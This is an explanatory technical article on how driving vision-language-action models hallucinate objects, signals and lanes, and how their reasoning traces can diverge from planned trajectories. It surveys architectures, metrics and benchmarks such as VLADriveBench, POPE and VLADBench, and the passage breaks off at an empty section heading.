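# Scene hallucination and reasoning-to-action errors in driving vision-language models

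## How a driving model turns camera images into words and a planned path

A driving vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images from a car's cameras, usually with some text such as a route instruction, and produces text about the road. A vision-language-action model (VLA) also produces a trajectory, which is the set of positions the car should occupy over the next few seconds. Many VLAs generate a reasoning trace before the trajectory. This is a passage of text that describes the scene and names a maneuver. The design responds to weaknesses in earlier networks that map images directly to a path. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes those networks as black boxes that generalize poorly to rare situations and cannot follow instructions in ordinary language. An engineer can read a VLA's trace to learn why the car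 braked, but only if the trace describes the road correctly and the trajectory matches the trace.

### Three errors in one scene

In one hypothetical scene, a car is traveling at 10 meters per second (36 km/h) on a straight street, and a pedestrian is standing in its lane 20 meters ahead. There are no traffic lights or other road users. A correct reasoning trace would read "A pedestrian is standing in the lane; stop," and the trajectory would end short of the pedestrian.

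Suppose the trace reads "The light ahead is red and a pedestrian is standing in the lane; stop," but only the pedestrian is real. The red light is a hallucination, which is a claim in the text that an object, signal, lane or event is present when it is not. The car stops, and stopping is still correct because of the pedestrian. If the road ahead were clear, the same hallucination could make the car stop in front of the traffic behind it.

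A logical slip is a contradiction or false inference within the trace, and it can occur even when the text describes the scene correctly. For example, a trace might read, "A pedestrian is standing in the lane. The pedestrian is not moving, so the lane is clear; keep speed." The facts about the pedestrian are right, but it does not follow that the lane is clear.

In a reasoning-to-action error, the model's text is correct but its trajectory doesn't follow from it. For example, the trace reads "A pedestrian is standing in the lane; stop," but the trajectory continues at 10 meters per second through the spot where the pedestrian stands. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 171 papers, warns that a model may describe a scene correctly and still output a poor trajectory.

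A reviewer can find a contradiction from the text alone, but has to compare the text with the image to find a hallucination, and with the trajectory to find a reasoning-to-action error.

Omissions should be counted separately from hallucinations. An omission is a failure to mention something present that matters for the driving decision, as when the trace for this street reads "Clear road; keep speed." A model that generates one short sentence per scene has little room to invent things, so it can have a low hallucination rate but may still leave out a lot that matters. For this reason, *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), an evaluation framework from Uber, scores "mentioning" separately from hallucination. It also checks whether mentions are accurate, for instance whether the text states a traffic light's color correctly. Not mentioning an object is only an omission if the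 object matters to the decision. In the paper's tests, two of the three models mentioned a stopped car less often once it had drifted to the edge of the view and no longer mattered.

### From pixels to a reasoning trace

Hu and colleagues write the general design as *a* = *H*(*F*(*x*)). The input *x* includes camera images, the car's recent motion and any instruction. *F* is the vision-language backbone, and *H* is the "head" that turns the backbone's internal representation into an action *a*.

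The backbone starts with a vision encoder. A language model operates on tokens, which for text are words or pieces of words, so the encoder has to convert each image into a sequence of comparable vectors. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), NVIDIA's paper on its driving VLA, describes an encoder that cuts an image into patches 14 pixels on a side, computes a feature vector for each patch, and then halves the grid's width and height. An image of 448 by 280 pixels gives 32 × 20 = 640 patches and, after the halving, 16 × 10 = 160 tokens. Each token covers a square of roughly 28 by 28 pixels, and a distant pedestrian may fill only one or two of them.

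More tokens mean slower inference, and a car often carries six to ten cameras. *Alpamayo-R1* therefore also supports an encoder that merges the images from all cameras into one three-dimensional representation of 288 tokens per time step, or about 41 tokens per image with seven cameras. The paper reports no major loss in driving performance from this compression. But driving performance here means the quality of the path, so the compression may still remove details needed for the text.

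*ORION* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a VLA from Huazhong University of Science and Technology and the carmaker Xiaomi EV that compresses image features using trained sets of query vectors. It uses 512 queries for the scene in general, 600 that feed detectors for objects, lanes and traffic signals, and 16 that retrieve relevant information from a memory of 16 earlier frames. The language model receives the scene and history tokens but not the detectors' results, so nothing in the design forces its text to agree with ORION's object detector.

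The backbone then generates the trace one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the image tokens, the motion history and the text so far. The program picks one token, appends it to the text and repeats. If the model invents a red light in the first sentence, that error stays in the input for everything generated afterward, which in many designs includes the path. Supervised training adjusts the network to assign high probability to the next token of a reference text. The training objective has no term that compares the text with the image, and *Alpamayo-R1* identifies this as a limitation of the method because a model trained this way may hallucinate causes that are not in the scene.

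The reference texts also have faults, because other models produced most of them. For ORION, Fu and colleagues used the vision-language model Qwen2-VL to annotate simulated driving automatically. NVIDIA built a set of 700,000 video segments with what it calls Chain of Causation labels, which link each driving decision, chosen from a fixed list, to its causes. People checked or wrote about 10 percent of the labels, and models such as GPT-5 produced the rest. *Alpamayo-R1* criticizes older datasets because their annotators, human or machine, saw the whole clip and cited events that happened after the decision. Such labels train a model to name things that are not in its images. NVIDIA's procedure allows only causes from the two seconds before the decision.

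### Three routes from text to path

A trajectory can be a list of coordinates, but the network need not output coordinates. *Alpamayo-R1* found that sensor noise in raw positions often hampered training, so the model predicts an acceleration and a curvature for each of 64 steps of a tenth of a second, and a simple motion model converts them into positions. On a straight road the conversion amounts to

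*v*ᵢ₊₁ = *v*ᵢ + 0.1 *a*ᵢ and *x*ᵢ₊₁ = *x*ᵢ + 0.05 (*v*ᵢ + *v*ᵢ₊₁),

with speed *v* and distance *x*. In the pedestrian scene, a steady acceleration of −4 m/s² brings the car to rest after 25 steps and 12.5 meters, 7.5 meters short of the pedestrian. Accelerations near zero put it at the pedestrian's position after 20 steps. The word "stop" and a run of zeros can come out of the same forward pass, and whether they do depends on how the text reaches the path.

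*AutoVLA* (Zhou, Cai and colleagues, 2025, University of California, Los Angeles) adds action tokens to the model's vocabulary, each of which stands for a small piece of motion. The reasoning trace and the actions form one sequence. After the last word of the trace, the same network generates action tokens with the whole trace in its input.

To train such a model, developers must first translate recorded paths into tokens. An early example, *DriveLM* (2023), divided waypoint coordinates into 256 bins and gave each bin a token. *AutoVLA-D* (2026), which uses a different codebook from AutoVLA's, works with motion relative to the car. It computes the forward movement between two steps as

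Δ*x*ₜ = (*x*ₜ − *x*ₜ₋₁) cos θₜ₋₁ + (*y*ₜ − *y*ₜ₋₁) sin θₜ₋₁,

where θ is the heading, and does the same for sideways movement and rotation. It then cuts the range between the 1st and 99th percentile of each quantity into equal bins and, for each step of a path, considers the 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations of the nearest bins. The most extreme swerves in the training data fall outside that range, so the vocabulary can only approximate them.

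**Alpamayo** hands the path to a second network, the action expert. While the language model processes the images, the motion history and its own trace, it stores intermediate values for every token, known as the key-value cache. The action expert reads this cache. It uses flow matching, a relative of the diffusion methods behind image generators: it starts from 64 random pairs of acceleration and curvature and nudges them in ten steps toward a plausible maneuver,

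*a*ₜ₊δ = *a*ₜ + δ · *v*(*a*ₜ, *o*, Reason), with δ = 0.1,

where *v* is now the direction of change that the expert predicts, *o* the observations and Reason the trace. In training, the developers mix a recorded control sequence with random noise and teach the expert to predict the direction from the noise to the recording. They block this training signal from flowing back into the language model, so the expert has to work with the internal state as it finds it. *Alpamayo-R1* does train the language model on 128 discrete action tokens per path as well, but the driving model does not use them at inference, because the expert is much faster.

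**ORION** connects its language model to its trajectory decoder through a single vector. The language model answers a series of questions about the scene, the recent past and the right action. A last question template ends in a special planning token, which depends on the scene tokens, the history tokens, the question and the generated answers. A variational autoencoder maps the planning token and the recorded path to probability distributions over a compact hidden space, and learns to bring the two distributions close together. A decoder then turns a point in that space into a trajectory. Fu and colleagues compared this design with a version that writes the path as plain text, using the same encoder and language model. The planning-token version completed 54.62 percent of simulated routes, and the text version completed 13.14 percent. Fu and colleagues suspect that language models handle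 numbers poorly.

All three designs let image information reach the path without passing through the text. AutoVLA's action tokens come after image tokens as well as words; Alpamayo's expert reads the image part of the cache; ORION's planning token depends directly on the scene tokens. In ordinary training data the image, the reference text and the recorded path agree, so a network can learn to produce the right path from the image without using the words. *Alpamayo-R1* acknowledges that training jointly on text and path does not by itself enforce agreement between them.

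The profiles below draw on the models' own papers and on later tests by Nguyen and colleagues and by Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, 2026).

| | AutoVLA | Alpamayo-R1 and 1.5 | ORION |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language backbone | Qwen2.5-VL | Cosmos-Reason (R1), Cosmos-Reason2 (1.5) | Vicuna v1.5 |
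| Cameras | Three views, four frames at 2 Hz | Four views in later tests; two front cameras in the R1 paper | Several views plus a memory of earlier frames |
| Text | Structured chain of thought with a rationale for the action | One sentence linking a cause to a decision | Several rounds of questions and answers |
| Path | Sequence of action tokens | 64 pairs of acceleration and curvature | Six candidates, one per navigation command |
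| Training | Supervised, then reinforcement learning | Differs by release | Supervised, on answers and paths together |

The Alpamayo R1 paper describes three training stages: training on action tokens, supervised training on the Chain of Causation labels, and reinforcement learning. In the last stage, the model generates several outputs for one scene, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. The score combines the quality of the reasoning trace, the quality of the path and the consistency between the two. However, Manalu and colleagues report that the publicly available R1 weights had supervised training only, and that Alpamayo 1.5 added the reinforcement learning. If so, the gains that the R1 paper credits to reinforcement learning do not apply to the released R1.

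A better result for Alpamayo 1.5 than for R1 cannot be attributed to reinforcement learning alone, because Nguyen and colleagues report that 1.5 also has a stronger backbone and more training data. The model page for NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-1.5-10B* (2026), released in March 2026, confirms the change of backbone. Manalu and colleagues, however, treat reinforcement learning as the only difference between the two releases. Both groups tested R1 and 1.5, so their findings may not carry over to NVIDIA's newer Alpamayo 2 Super, which NVIDIA describes as a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model joined to a 2-billion-parameter action expert.

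### Recorded roads and simulated ones

Testers score trajectories in two ways. An open-loop test gives the model recorded images up to some moment and compares its plan with what the human driver did next, without carrying out the plan. In a closed-loop test, the model drives, usually in a simulator. Its actions change what it sees next, so small errors can build up or cancel out.

The usual open-loop measure is the average displacement error (ADE), the mean distance between corresponding points of two trajectories. For a planned path *w* and a recorded path *w*\* of *H* points,

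ADE = (1/*H*) Σᵢ ‖*w*ᵢ − *w*ᵢ\*‖.

The final displacement error (FDE) measures the distance at the last point only. Suppose the recorded driver in the pedestrian scene braked at 4 m/s² and the model plans to keep its speed. Over 64 steps, the ADE is about 21.5 meters and the FDE 51.5 meters. ADE measures distance from the recording rather than danger. A plan that brakes more gently and stops 8 meters past where the driver did would hit the pedestrian with an ADE below 8 meters. Some papers report a more lenient variant. *Alpamayo-R1* uses minADE₆, which draws six trajectories from the model and scores only the one closest to the recording. If five of the six hit the pedestrian and the sixth matches the driver exactly, minADE₆ is zero.

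Four sources supply most of the test material for these models.

- nuScenes contains recorded real driving, with camera images and the path the car took. DriveLM adds questions and answers about the scenes; Manalu and colleagues use a validation set of 799 of them.
- NAVSIM also starts from recordings, but it works out where the planned path would have led and combines collisions, progress and comfort into a single score. The camera images do not respond to the plan.
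- PhysicalAI-AV is NVIDIA's collection of real driving in the input format that Alpamayo expects. Manalu and colleagues draw 349 driving events from it.
- CARLA is a driving simulator, and it allows closed-loop tests. Bench2Drive, a benchmark built on it, has 220 short routes covering 44 kinds of interactive situation.

Simulated scenes also let a tester decide what is on the road. Nguyen and colleagues built CARLA scenes with exactly one critical feature each, such as a pedestrian or a stop sign, so they knew which claims in a trace were invented. But simulated scenes are less realistic. ORION learned from CARLA images, whereas both Alpamayo models learned from real ones, so some of Alpamayo's errors in CARLA may come from the unfamiliar graphics. AlpaSim, NVIDIA's simulator, avoids some of this problem by reconstructing three-dimensional scenes from real recordings, but in the tests for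 *Alpamayo-R1* the other cars and pedestrians repeated their recorded movements whatever the model did.

Open-loop and closed-loop results can rank models differently. In the Bench2Drive results that Fu and colleagues compiled, DriveTransformer-Large had a smaller open-loop error than ORION (0.62 meters against 0.68) but completed fewer routes (35.01 percent against 54.62). Training ORION on question answering as well as planning raised its success rate from 44.66 to 54.62 percent, while its open-loop error stayed at 0.68 meters.

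### What a trajectory score leaves out

The formula for ADE does not include the text, and neither does a collision count or a success rate. If the trace for the pedestrian scene cites a nonexistent red light but the car stops in the right place, the model gets the same score as one with a truthful trace.

A model can also plan a correct path without using its reasoning. If the recorded driver was already braking when the test begins, the model can predict the stop from the car's speed history, without the image or the text. Fu and colleagues note that models readily overfit to this kind of information in open-loop tests. According to Manalu and colleagues, the path planner in the driving model OmniDrive does not take the reasoning text as input, so any text could accompany a given plan. Models do not need readable reasoning to score well. Tang and colleagues list OneVL, which reasons in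 six hidden vectors and scored 88.84 on NAVSIM, against 88.29 for a comparison version with a written chain of thought.

Training on reasoning traces seems to improve paths. On a set of difficult scenes, *Alpamayo-R1* reports a minADE₆ of 0.868 meters for a model trained on traces and trajectories, compared with 0.994 meters for one trained on trajectories alone. But the gain may come from better internal features that the network learned from the training traces, in which case it would remain even if the traces generated on the road were partly false or had no effect on the path. Nguyen and colleagues note that ORION generates text that contradicts itself and that Alpamayo's traces can switch between turning left and turning right from one step to the next, although both models do well on trajectory measures.

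Grading the trace as well as the path does not show whether one influenced the other. An evaluator can compare the trace with a reference answer and the path with a recording, and a model can pass both tests even if its path depends on something other than the trace. Manalu and colleagues raise this objection to the standard evaluations.

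## Counting invented objects, signals and lanes

A hallucination rate is the number of invented items divided by the number of chances to invent one. To calculate it, a tester splits the model's text into claims that can each be true or false, checks each claim against a record of what was on the road, and chooses the denominator. Each step leaves room for judgment, so two testers can get very different rates for the same model on the same images.

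### From a sentence to a rate

The trace "A cyclist is ahead in the right lane and the light is red; slow down" makes four claims about the scene: there is a cyclist, the cyclist is in the right lane, there is a traffic light, and the light is red. "Slow down" is a decision, which the tester has to compare with the path instead. If the cyclist is real but in the left lane, the first claim is true and the second is false. A tester who treats them as one claim must either count a real cyclist as invented or miss the lane error. If there is no traffic light, the tester should leave out the color claim to avoid counting one invented light twice.

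Mahawatta Dona, Rokanas and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Systematic Qualification of Vision-Language Models for Automotive Perception Systems*, avoided the splitting by restricting what the model could write. They prompted it for a comma-separated list of cars, buses, trucks, bicycles, motorcycles, pedestrians and traffic lights with their colors, with one word for each object. They gave 1,000 daytime front-camera images from the Boston part of nuScenes to GPT-4o, GPT-4.5-preview and the open model LLaVA. Two people relabeled the images by hand because earlier work had found errors in the nuScenes annotations. A program then compared the model's lists with these labels, using a table of synonyms. If there are two cars, "car, car, car" contains one invention and "car" contains one omission.

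The procedure is repeatable, but its rules affect the count. The prompt tells the model to ignore pedestrians on sidewalks, and the human labels leave them out too. If the model fails to follow the prompt and lists a real pedestrian on a sidewalk, the comparison would count that pedestrian as invented. Mahawatta Dona and colleagues also use "hallucination" for objects the model fails to report, so a total under their definition would include both invented and missed objects.

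A fixed list does not work for a reasoning trace because "a man is stepping off the curb" and "pedestrian entering the road" may describe the same person. *A Low-Rank Method for Vision Language Model Hallucination Mitigation in Autonomous Driving* (2025) points out that exact matching becomes infeasible once a model describes scenes in its own words. Nguyen and colleagues use language models as judges in VLADriveBench. GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini Pro 2.5 each receive the trace, the type and position of the real object, and some worked examples. The judges decide by majority vote what action the trace states, whether it mentions the object, what color the traffic light is and whether the trace contains a hallucination.

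To check the judges, a person labeled 200 traces independently. Nguyen and colleagues report the agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed share of agreement and *p*ₑ the share expected by chance. The correction matters when hallucinations are rare. If 10 percent of traces contain one, two labelers who guess at that rate will agree 82 percent of the time. The judges reached a kappa of 0.968 for hallucination, 0.969 for mentions, 0.949 for the stated action and 1.000 for light color. On 200 traces, 0.968 corresponds to roughly one to three disagreements, depending on how common hallucinations were. Only one person did the checking, and the sample came from simple scenes with a known list of contents, so the agreement may be lower on a crowded street.

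The remaining choice is whether to divide by frames or by claims. Suppose a model describes 100 frames with three claims each, and 20 of the descriptions contain one invented claim. The per-frame rate, 20 percent (20/100), is the chance that a description contains an invention, while the per-claim rate, 6.7 percent (20/300), is the chance that a single claim is invented.

The per-frame rate rises with the length of the text. If each claim independently has a 6.7 percent chance of being invented, a text of *n* claims contains at least one invented claim with probability 1 − (1 − 0.067)ⁿ, which is about 19 percent for three claims and 50 percent for ten.

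A tester can also divide by the number of frames in which the error was possible. If all 20 inventions are red lights, and 60 of the 100 frames show a real red light, the model invented a red light in 20 of the other 40 frames, or 50 percent. Successive frames are also not independent. At ten texts per second, an invented car that persists for two seconds appears in the texts for 20 frames, and the tester has to decide whether to count one hallucination or 20.

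### CHAIR and POPE

Researchers who worked on image captions had the same two rates before driving models wrote reasoning traces. CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance) dates from 2018. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, give its formulas as

CHAIRᵢ = invented objects / all objects mentioned,

CHAIRₛ = captions with an invented object / all captions.

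If each claim in the example above names one object, CHAIRᵢ is 6.7 percent and CHAIRₛ is 20 percent.

Li and colleagues found that the wording of the prompt could greatly change the result. When they asked an early version of LLaVA for "a short caption", 32.7 percent of its captions contained an invented object. When they asked for "a brief description", the figure was 62.7 percent, and the captions were about 40 percent longer. Changing the prompt also reversed the order of two models on CHAIRᵢ. InstructBLIP had the lowest rates, and its captions averaged about eight words. CHAIR does not measure how many of the objects present a caption mentions, so very short captions have an advantage.

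Their alternative, POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), replaces the caption with questions such as "Is there a car in the image?" Half of the questions name objects that are present and half name absent ones. The tester picks the absent objects in one of three ways:

- at random;
- from the objects that are most frequent in the whole dataset;
- from the objects that most often appear together with those in the image, which POPE calls adversarial sampling.

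The last two methods follow from an earlier finding in the same paper. For the four models that Li and colleagues examined, about half of the invented objects were among the ten most frequent in the image collection. A driving version of adversarial sampling would include questions about traffic lights at junctions that have none.

Yes-or-no questions avoid the problem of caption length, but a model can strongly favor one answer. On POPE with randomly chosen absent objects, mPLUG-Owl answered yes to 96 percent of the questions. It found 99.5 percent of the real objects but answered only 53.3 percent of the questions correctly. Its F1 score, which combines the share of real objects found with the share of yes answers that were correct, was 68.1, while always answering yes would score 66.7. Reports of POPE results should therefore include the share of yes answers. POPE also tests only answers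 to direct questions, so it can miss a driving model that correctly answers that there is no red light but still mentions one in its trace when it isn't asked.

### VLADriveBench: one object on an empty road

VLADriveBench scores the text that a model writes while it drives. Each of its CARLA scenes has one critical feature, clear weather and no background traffic. Seven scenes have a pedestrian who stands in the lane, walks along it or crosses it. In two of the four crossing scenes, the pedestrian will be out of the way when the car arrives. Two scenes have a stopped car, either in the model's lane or in the next one. Three junctions have a traffic light, each tested on red and on green, and three have a stop sign. The feature is 50 to 80 meters ahead when the car reaches cruising speed. The team ran each of the 18 configurations three times with ORION, Alpamayo R1 and Alpamayo 1.5.

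The table below gives hallucination rates in percent, by distance from the feature. Each cell lists the rates for ORION, Alpamayo R1 and Alpamayo 1.5, in that order. A dash means there were too few observations.

| Scene | More than 20 m | 10 to 20 m | Less than 10 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in lane | 71.8 / 20.8 / 19.4 | 59.8 / 19.9 / 17.7 | 49.6 / 18.8 / 17.0 |
| Pedestrian crossing | 35.6 / 3.0 / 3.9 | 55.2 / 1.9 / 1.6 | 32.2 / 2.3 / 4.4 |
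| Stopped car in lane | 31.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 7.8 / 0.0 / – |
| Stopped car in next lane | 30.5 / 0.0 / 1.4 | 39.4 / 39.7 / 11.7 | 2.2 / 34.5 / 21.7 |
| Red light | 8.9 / 13.8 / 11.1 | 1.6 / 18.1 / 10.7 | 13.7 / 6.2 / 3.9 |
| Green light | 21.8 / 8.2 / 7.5 | 11.6 / 18.0 / 14.6 | 7.0 / 3.5 / 2.4 |
| Stop sign | 27.1 / 0.7 / 1.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.6 | 3.2 / 0.0 / 1.3 |

The paper's text gives ORION's hallucination rate in pedestrian scenes as 60 to 72 percent, but the rates in its table range from 32.2 to 71.8 percent. The text also describes hallucination as near zero for all models when a stopped car blocks the lane, but ORION's rate was 31.0 percent while the car was still far away.

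ORION mostly invents vehicles. On one city street with no other road users, its text described a stationary car 30 meters straight ahead. This phantom car appeared so regularly that Nguyen and colleagues removed it from the count as a known artifact. With it included, the rate for crossing pedestrians would reach 84 percent from the object-listing part of the trace alone. The filter helps researchers see what else the model invents, but the unfiltered rate is the right one for an engineer deciding whether to trust the text, which still contains the phantom car.

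Most of the errors behind R1's 39.7 percent for a car in the next lane were false descriptions of what the real car was doing, for example that a white sedan was overtaking when it was standing still. An invented action like this could affect a lane change, but R1 did detect a car that was there. The figure comes from three runs of one scene, and the rates for a pedestrian in the lane come from nine runs. With so few runs and no confidence intervals in the table, small differences between cells mean little.

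Nguyen and colleagues do not state the denominator. The judges label whole traces, so the percentages are probably shares of traces with at least one hallucination. That would raise ORION's rate, because its answers are much longer than Alpamayo's single sentence. If an ORION trace held eight independent claims and an R1 trace held two, the rates for a distant pedestrian in the lane, 71.8 and 20.8 percent, would correspond to about 15 and 11 percent per claim. Those claim counts are assumptions, but they show that length could account for much of the gap. ORION's long answers also give it more chances to contradict itself, which it often does.

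### Missed pedestrians and wrong light colors

In the scenes where a pedestrian in the lane was the only other person on the road, ORION's text mentioned the pedestrian in 38.5 percent of cases beyond 20 meters, 25.4 percent between 10 and 20 meters, and 100 percent within 10 meters. At both longer distances, more of its traces contained something invented than mentioned the pedestrian. The two Alpamayo models mentioned the pedestrian in 71 to 76 percent of cases at the longer distances, and within 10 meters in 83.3 percent (R1) and 86.0 percent (1.5). When a stopped car blocked the lane, all three models mentioned it at least 99 percent of the time.

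ORION's text mentioned stop signs beyond 20 meters in 17.3 percent of cases, compared with 62.2 percent for R1 and 56.6 percent for Alpamayo 1.5. A reader might expect a higher rate from ORION because it was trained in CARLA.

For traffic lights, VLADriveBench reports color accuracy only for traces that mention the light. Multiplying it by the mention rate gives the share of all traces that correctly report a red light:

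| Red light | ORION | Alpamayo R1 | Alpamayo 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned, 10 to 20 m | 100% | 51.0% | 50.8% |
| Color right if mentioned | 80.7% | 97.8% | 84.1% |
| Mentioned with the right color | 81% | 50% | 43% |
| Mentioned, under 10 m | 85.5% | 74.8% | 88.5% |
| Color right if mentioned | 54.0% | 72.1% | 87.3% |
| Mentioned with the right color | 46% | 54% | 77% |

ORION describes the light best at medium distance and worst at close range, where its text gets the color wrong in almost half of the cases in which it mentions a red light. Calling a red light green is arguably a hallucination too, since it reports a signal that is not there, but VLADriveBench labels color separately, so both tables are relevant. R1 had the opposite problem with green lights. Between 10 and 20 meters, it named the right color in only 40.9 percent of the traces that mentioned the light, and a car that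 acted on the wrong color might stop for no reason.

Nguyen and colleagues expect the Alpamayo models to produce better text on images like those in their training data, since CARLA's graphics are unfamiliar to them. On one empty residential road, Alpamayo 1.5's traces mentioned speed bumps and animals that did not exist, and the car failed to finish the route in all four attempts. The team doesn't know how much lower the hallucination rates would be on real roads, because licensing restrictions kept them from testing the models on suitable data. ORION also invented vehicles, but unfamiliar graphics don't explain those errors because it was trained in CARLA.

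The benchmark deliberately separates the text from the driving. ORION scores higher than the Alpamayo models on agreement between text and action despite its hallucinations. In further experiments, Nguyen and colleagues replaced the text to test whether it had any influence.

### Factuality tests on real images

Broader benchmarks use real images and more models, but they usually score answers to questions. *AutoTrust* (Hua, Gao and colleagues, 2024) compared two general models with four fine-tuned for driving. On yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions from five datasets, the general models GPT-4o-mini and LLaVA-v1.6 averaged 56.1 and 54.1 percent correct, while the driving models ranged from 32.9 percent (EM-VLM4AD) to 51.1 percent (Dolphins). However, Dolphins had the best score on one dataset, with 74.7 percent against 66.8 percent for LLaVA-v1.6.

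In *AutoTrust*, GPT-4o-mini scored 98.2 on open-ended questions, although it got nearly half of the closed questions wrong. GPT-4o rated each answer and a reference answer for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and detail together. The open-ended score is the ratio of the two ratings, not a percentage of true statements, so a well-written answer that invents a car can still score well. OpenAI developed both the judge and GPT-4o-mini, the top-scoring model.

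These models are old by now, and newer tests include Alpamayo 1.5. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Mammen, Mammen and colleagues, 2026) compares it with four other models of up to about 10 billion parameters. Alpamayo 1.5 had the highest accuracy, 50.0 percent, on 1,117 questions about nuScenes scenes, some of which ask whether objects are present or how many there are. On 1,000 questions from French driving-theory tests it had the lowest, 45.5 percent, and Qwen3.5-9B had the highest, 55.8 percent. Adding artificial glare to the nuScenes images cut Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy from 42.1 to 29.5 percent and Alpamayo 1.5's from 50.0 to 45.1 percent.

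Mammen and colleagues tested whether errors could be filtered out by the model's confidence, using an uncertainty score that also accounts for how much the image contributed to the answer. They measured how well the score separated right answers from wrong ones on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Alpamayo 1.5 reached 51.7 on clean nuScenes images. The best of the five models reached 67.0.

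These accuracies can't be converted into hallucination rates, because the benchmark doesn't distinguish invented objects from missed ones. If three cars are on the road, it marks both "four" and "two" wrong.

### Lanes and road layout

A false claim about lanes can be as serious as an invented car. If a trace mentions a left-turn lane where the road has only oncoming traffic, the planned path may lead into that traffic. There is little evidence on invented lanes. The available benchmarks test whether a model understands the lanes in an image, but do not count lanes it makes up in its own text.

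VLADBench, a separate benchmark from VLADriveBench, comes closest to a broad survey. Li, Tian and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Fine-Grained Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models in Autonomous Driving*. It has 12,000 questions with fixed answer formats, divided into 29 tasks. Several tasks concern lanes: recognizing a lane's type, deciding whether a lane change is possible, and matching traffic lights or signs to the lanes they govern.

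| VLADBench task | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | DriveLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane recognition | 63.5 | 70.9 | 73.4 |
| Lane change | 49.6 | 54.6 | 13.9 |
| Light to lane | 42.9 | 43.7 | 28.1 |
| Sign to lane | 41.8 | 41.2 | 21.1 |

Driving-specific training helped DriveLM recognize lanes but evidently did not teach it how they relate to each other. The scores combine accuracy with other measures. In the three relation tasks, accuracy makes up half of the score, and a fifth depends on whether the model followed the required answer format. In another experiment, the VLADBench team gave the models correct descriptions of the signs, lights and lane types. GPT-4o's accuracy at matching signs to lanes rose by 10.6 points, but accuracy on the relation tasks stayed around 60 percent. Many of the mistakes therefore remain even when the individual elements are correctly identified for the model.

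*Are VLMs Ready for Lane Topology Awareness in Autonomous Driving?* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) examines road topology, meaning which lanes connect and how they lie relative to each other. Its benchmark, TopoAware-Bench, gives a model a camera view and a map-like view from above, with lane segments highlighted in color. The model has to determine whether a segment lies in an intersection, whether two segments connect end to end, which of two is on the left, and whether two arrows point the same way. GPT-4o averaged 73.5 percent, compared with 46.0 percent for random guessing. The driving models RoboTron-Drive and Dolphins did barely better than guessing, at 50.3 and 47.1 percent.

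The connection task allows a rough estimate of how often a model accepts a connection that does not exist. About half of the pairs are unconnected, so accuracy is close to the average of the share of connected pairs that the model accepts and the share of unconnected pairs that it rejects. GPT-4o had an accuracy of 81.5 percent and accepted 75.2 percent of the connected pairs, so it must have wrongly accepted roughly one unconnected pair in eight. Gemini-2.5-Flash was slightly more accurate, at 83.9 percent, but wrongly accepted about one in four. GPT-4o would be the safer of the two for a planner that might follow a nonexistent connection, despite its lower accuracy.

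This estimate covers only answers to direct questions about highlighted lanes, and the models in both lane benchmarks date from 2025 or earlier. Measuring invented lanes in reasoning traces would require comparing every lane a trace mentions with a reliable map of the scene's lanes, including their connections and permitted turns. VLADriveBench's method could be extended to do this because CARLA's roads are known in advance, but the benchmark's current scenes vary pedestrians, cars, lights and signs, and it has no category for lane errors.

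## Testing whether descriptions come from the image, and reducing invention

A driving model can describe a road correctly without using the camera. If most cars in a dataset drive straight ahead, a model that always writes "the car ahead is going straight" will have a low error count, but it will be wrong whenever the car ahead turns. A tester can expose this guessing by changing the image and checking whether the text changes too.

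### Where invented objects come from

*Hallucination Elimination and Semantic Enhancement Framework for Vision-Language Models in Traffic Scenarios* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) traces hallucinations to the training data, the vision components and the language model. A small or uniform dataset contains few unusual scenes. A weak vision encoder, or a weak connection between the encoder and the language model, loses detail. The language model also adds errors by relying on which words usually follow others, a tendency known as a language prior. For example, "red" is a likely next word after "The car is waiting because the traffic light is", regardless of what the image shows.

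Fan and colleagues photographed their university campus on a dim evening when most of the traffic was students on bicycles, and mPLUG-Owl3 reported cars. The researchers suspect a statistical bias, since cars are among the most common objects in traffic images. The model also described a wide flight of stairs as a bench, which looks more like a failure of vision. A larger language model doesn't necessarily help. On CODA, a collection of unusual road scenes, LLaVA-1.6 was tested with POPE questions in which the absent objects were frequent ones. Its F1 score was 70.3 with 13 billion parameters and 73.9 with 7 billion.

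Unbalanced training answers encourage guessing. Xie, Kong and colleagues found in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* that "Going Ahead" was the right answer to about 78.6 percent of DriveLM's multiple-choice questions about what the car will do next. A model could score 78.6 percent by always giving that answer. It could also reduce its training loss considerably by giving "Going Ahead" a probability of 0.786 in every scene, before it had learned anything from the images.

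Some metrics also reward a model for learning the wording of the reference answers. ROUGE-L, a text-summarization metric, finds the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. If the reference answer is "The car is going straight and driving slowly," the false answer "The car is turning left and driving slowly" shares six of its eight words and gets an F1 score of 0.75. The true answer "It crawls straight ahead" shares one word and gets about 0.17. On open-ended prediction questions, the fine-tuned DriveLM model beat the other models by a wide margin on ROUGE-L, but it fell behind GPT-4o and Qwen2-VL-72B when GPT-3.5 graded the answers against a detailed rubric. Xie and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on this small dataset had mainly taught DriveLM the answer template.

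### Blacking out or degrading the image

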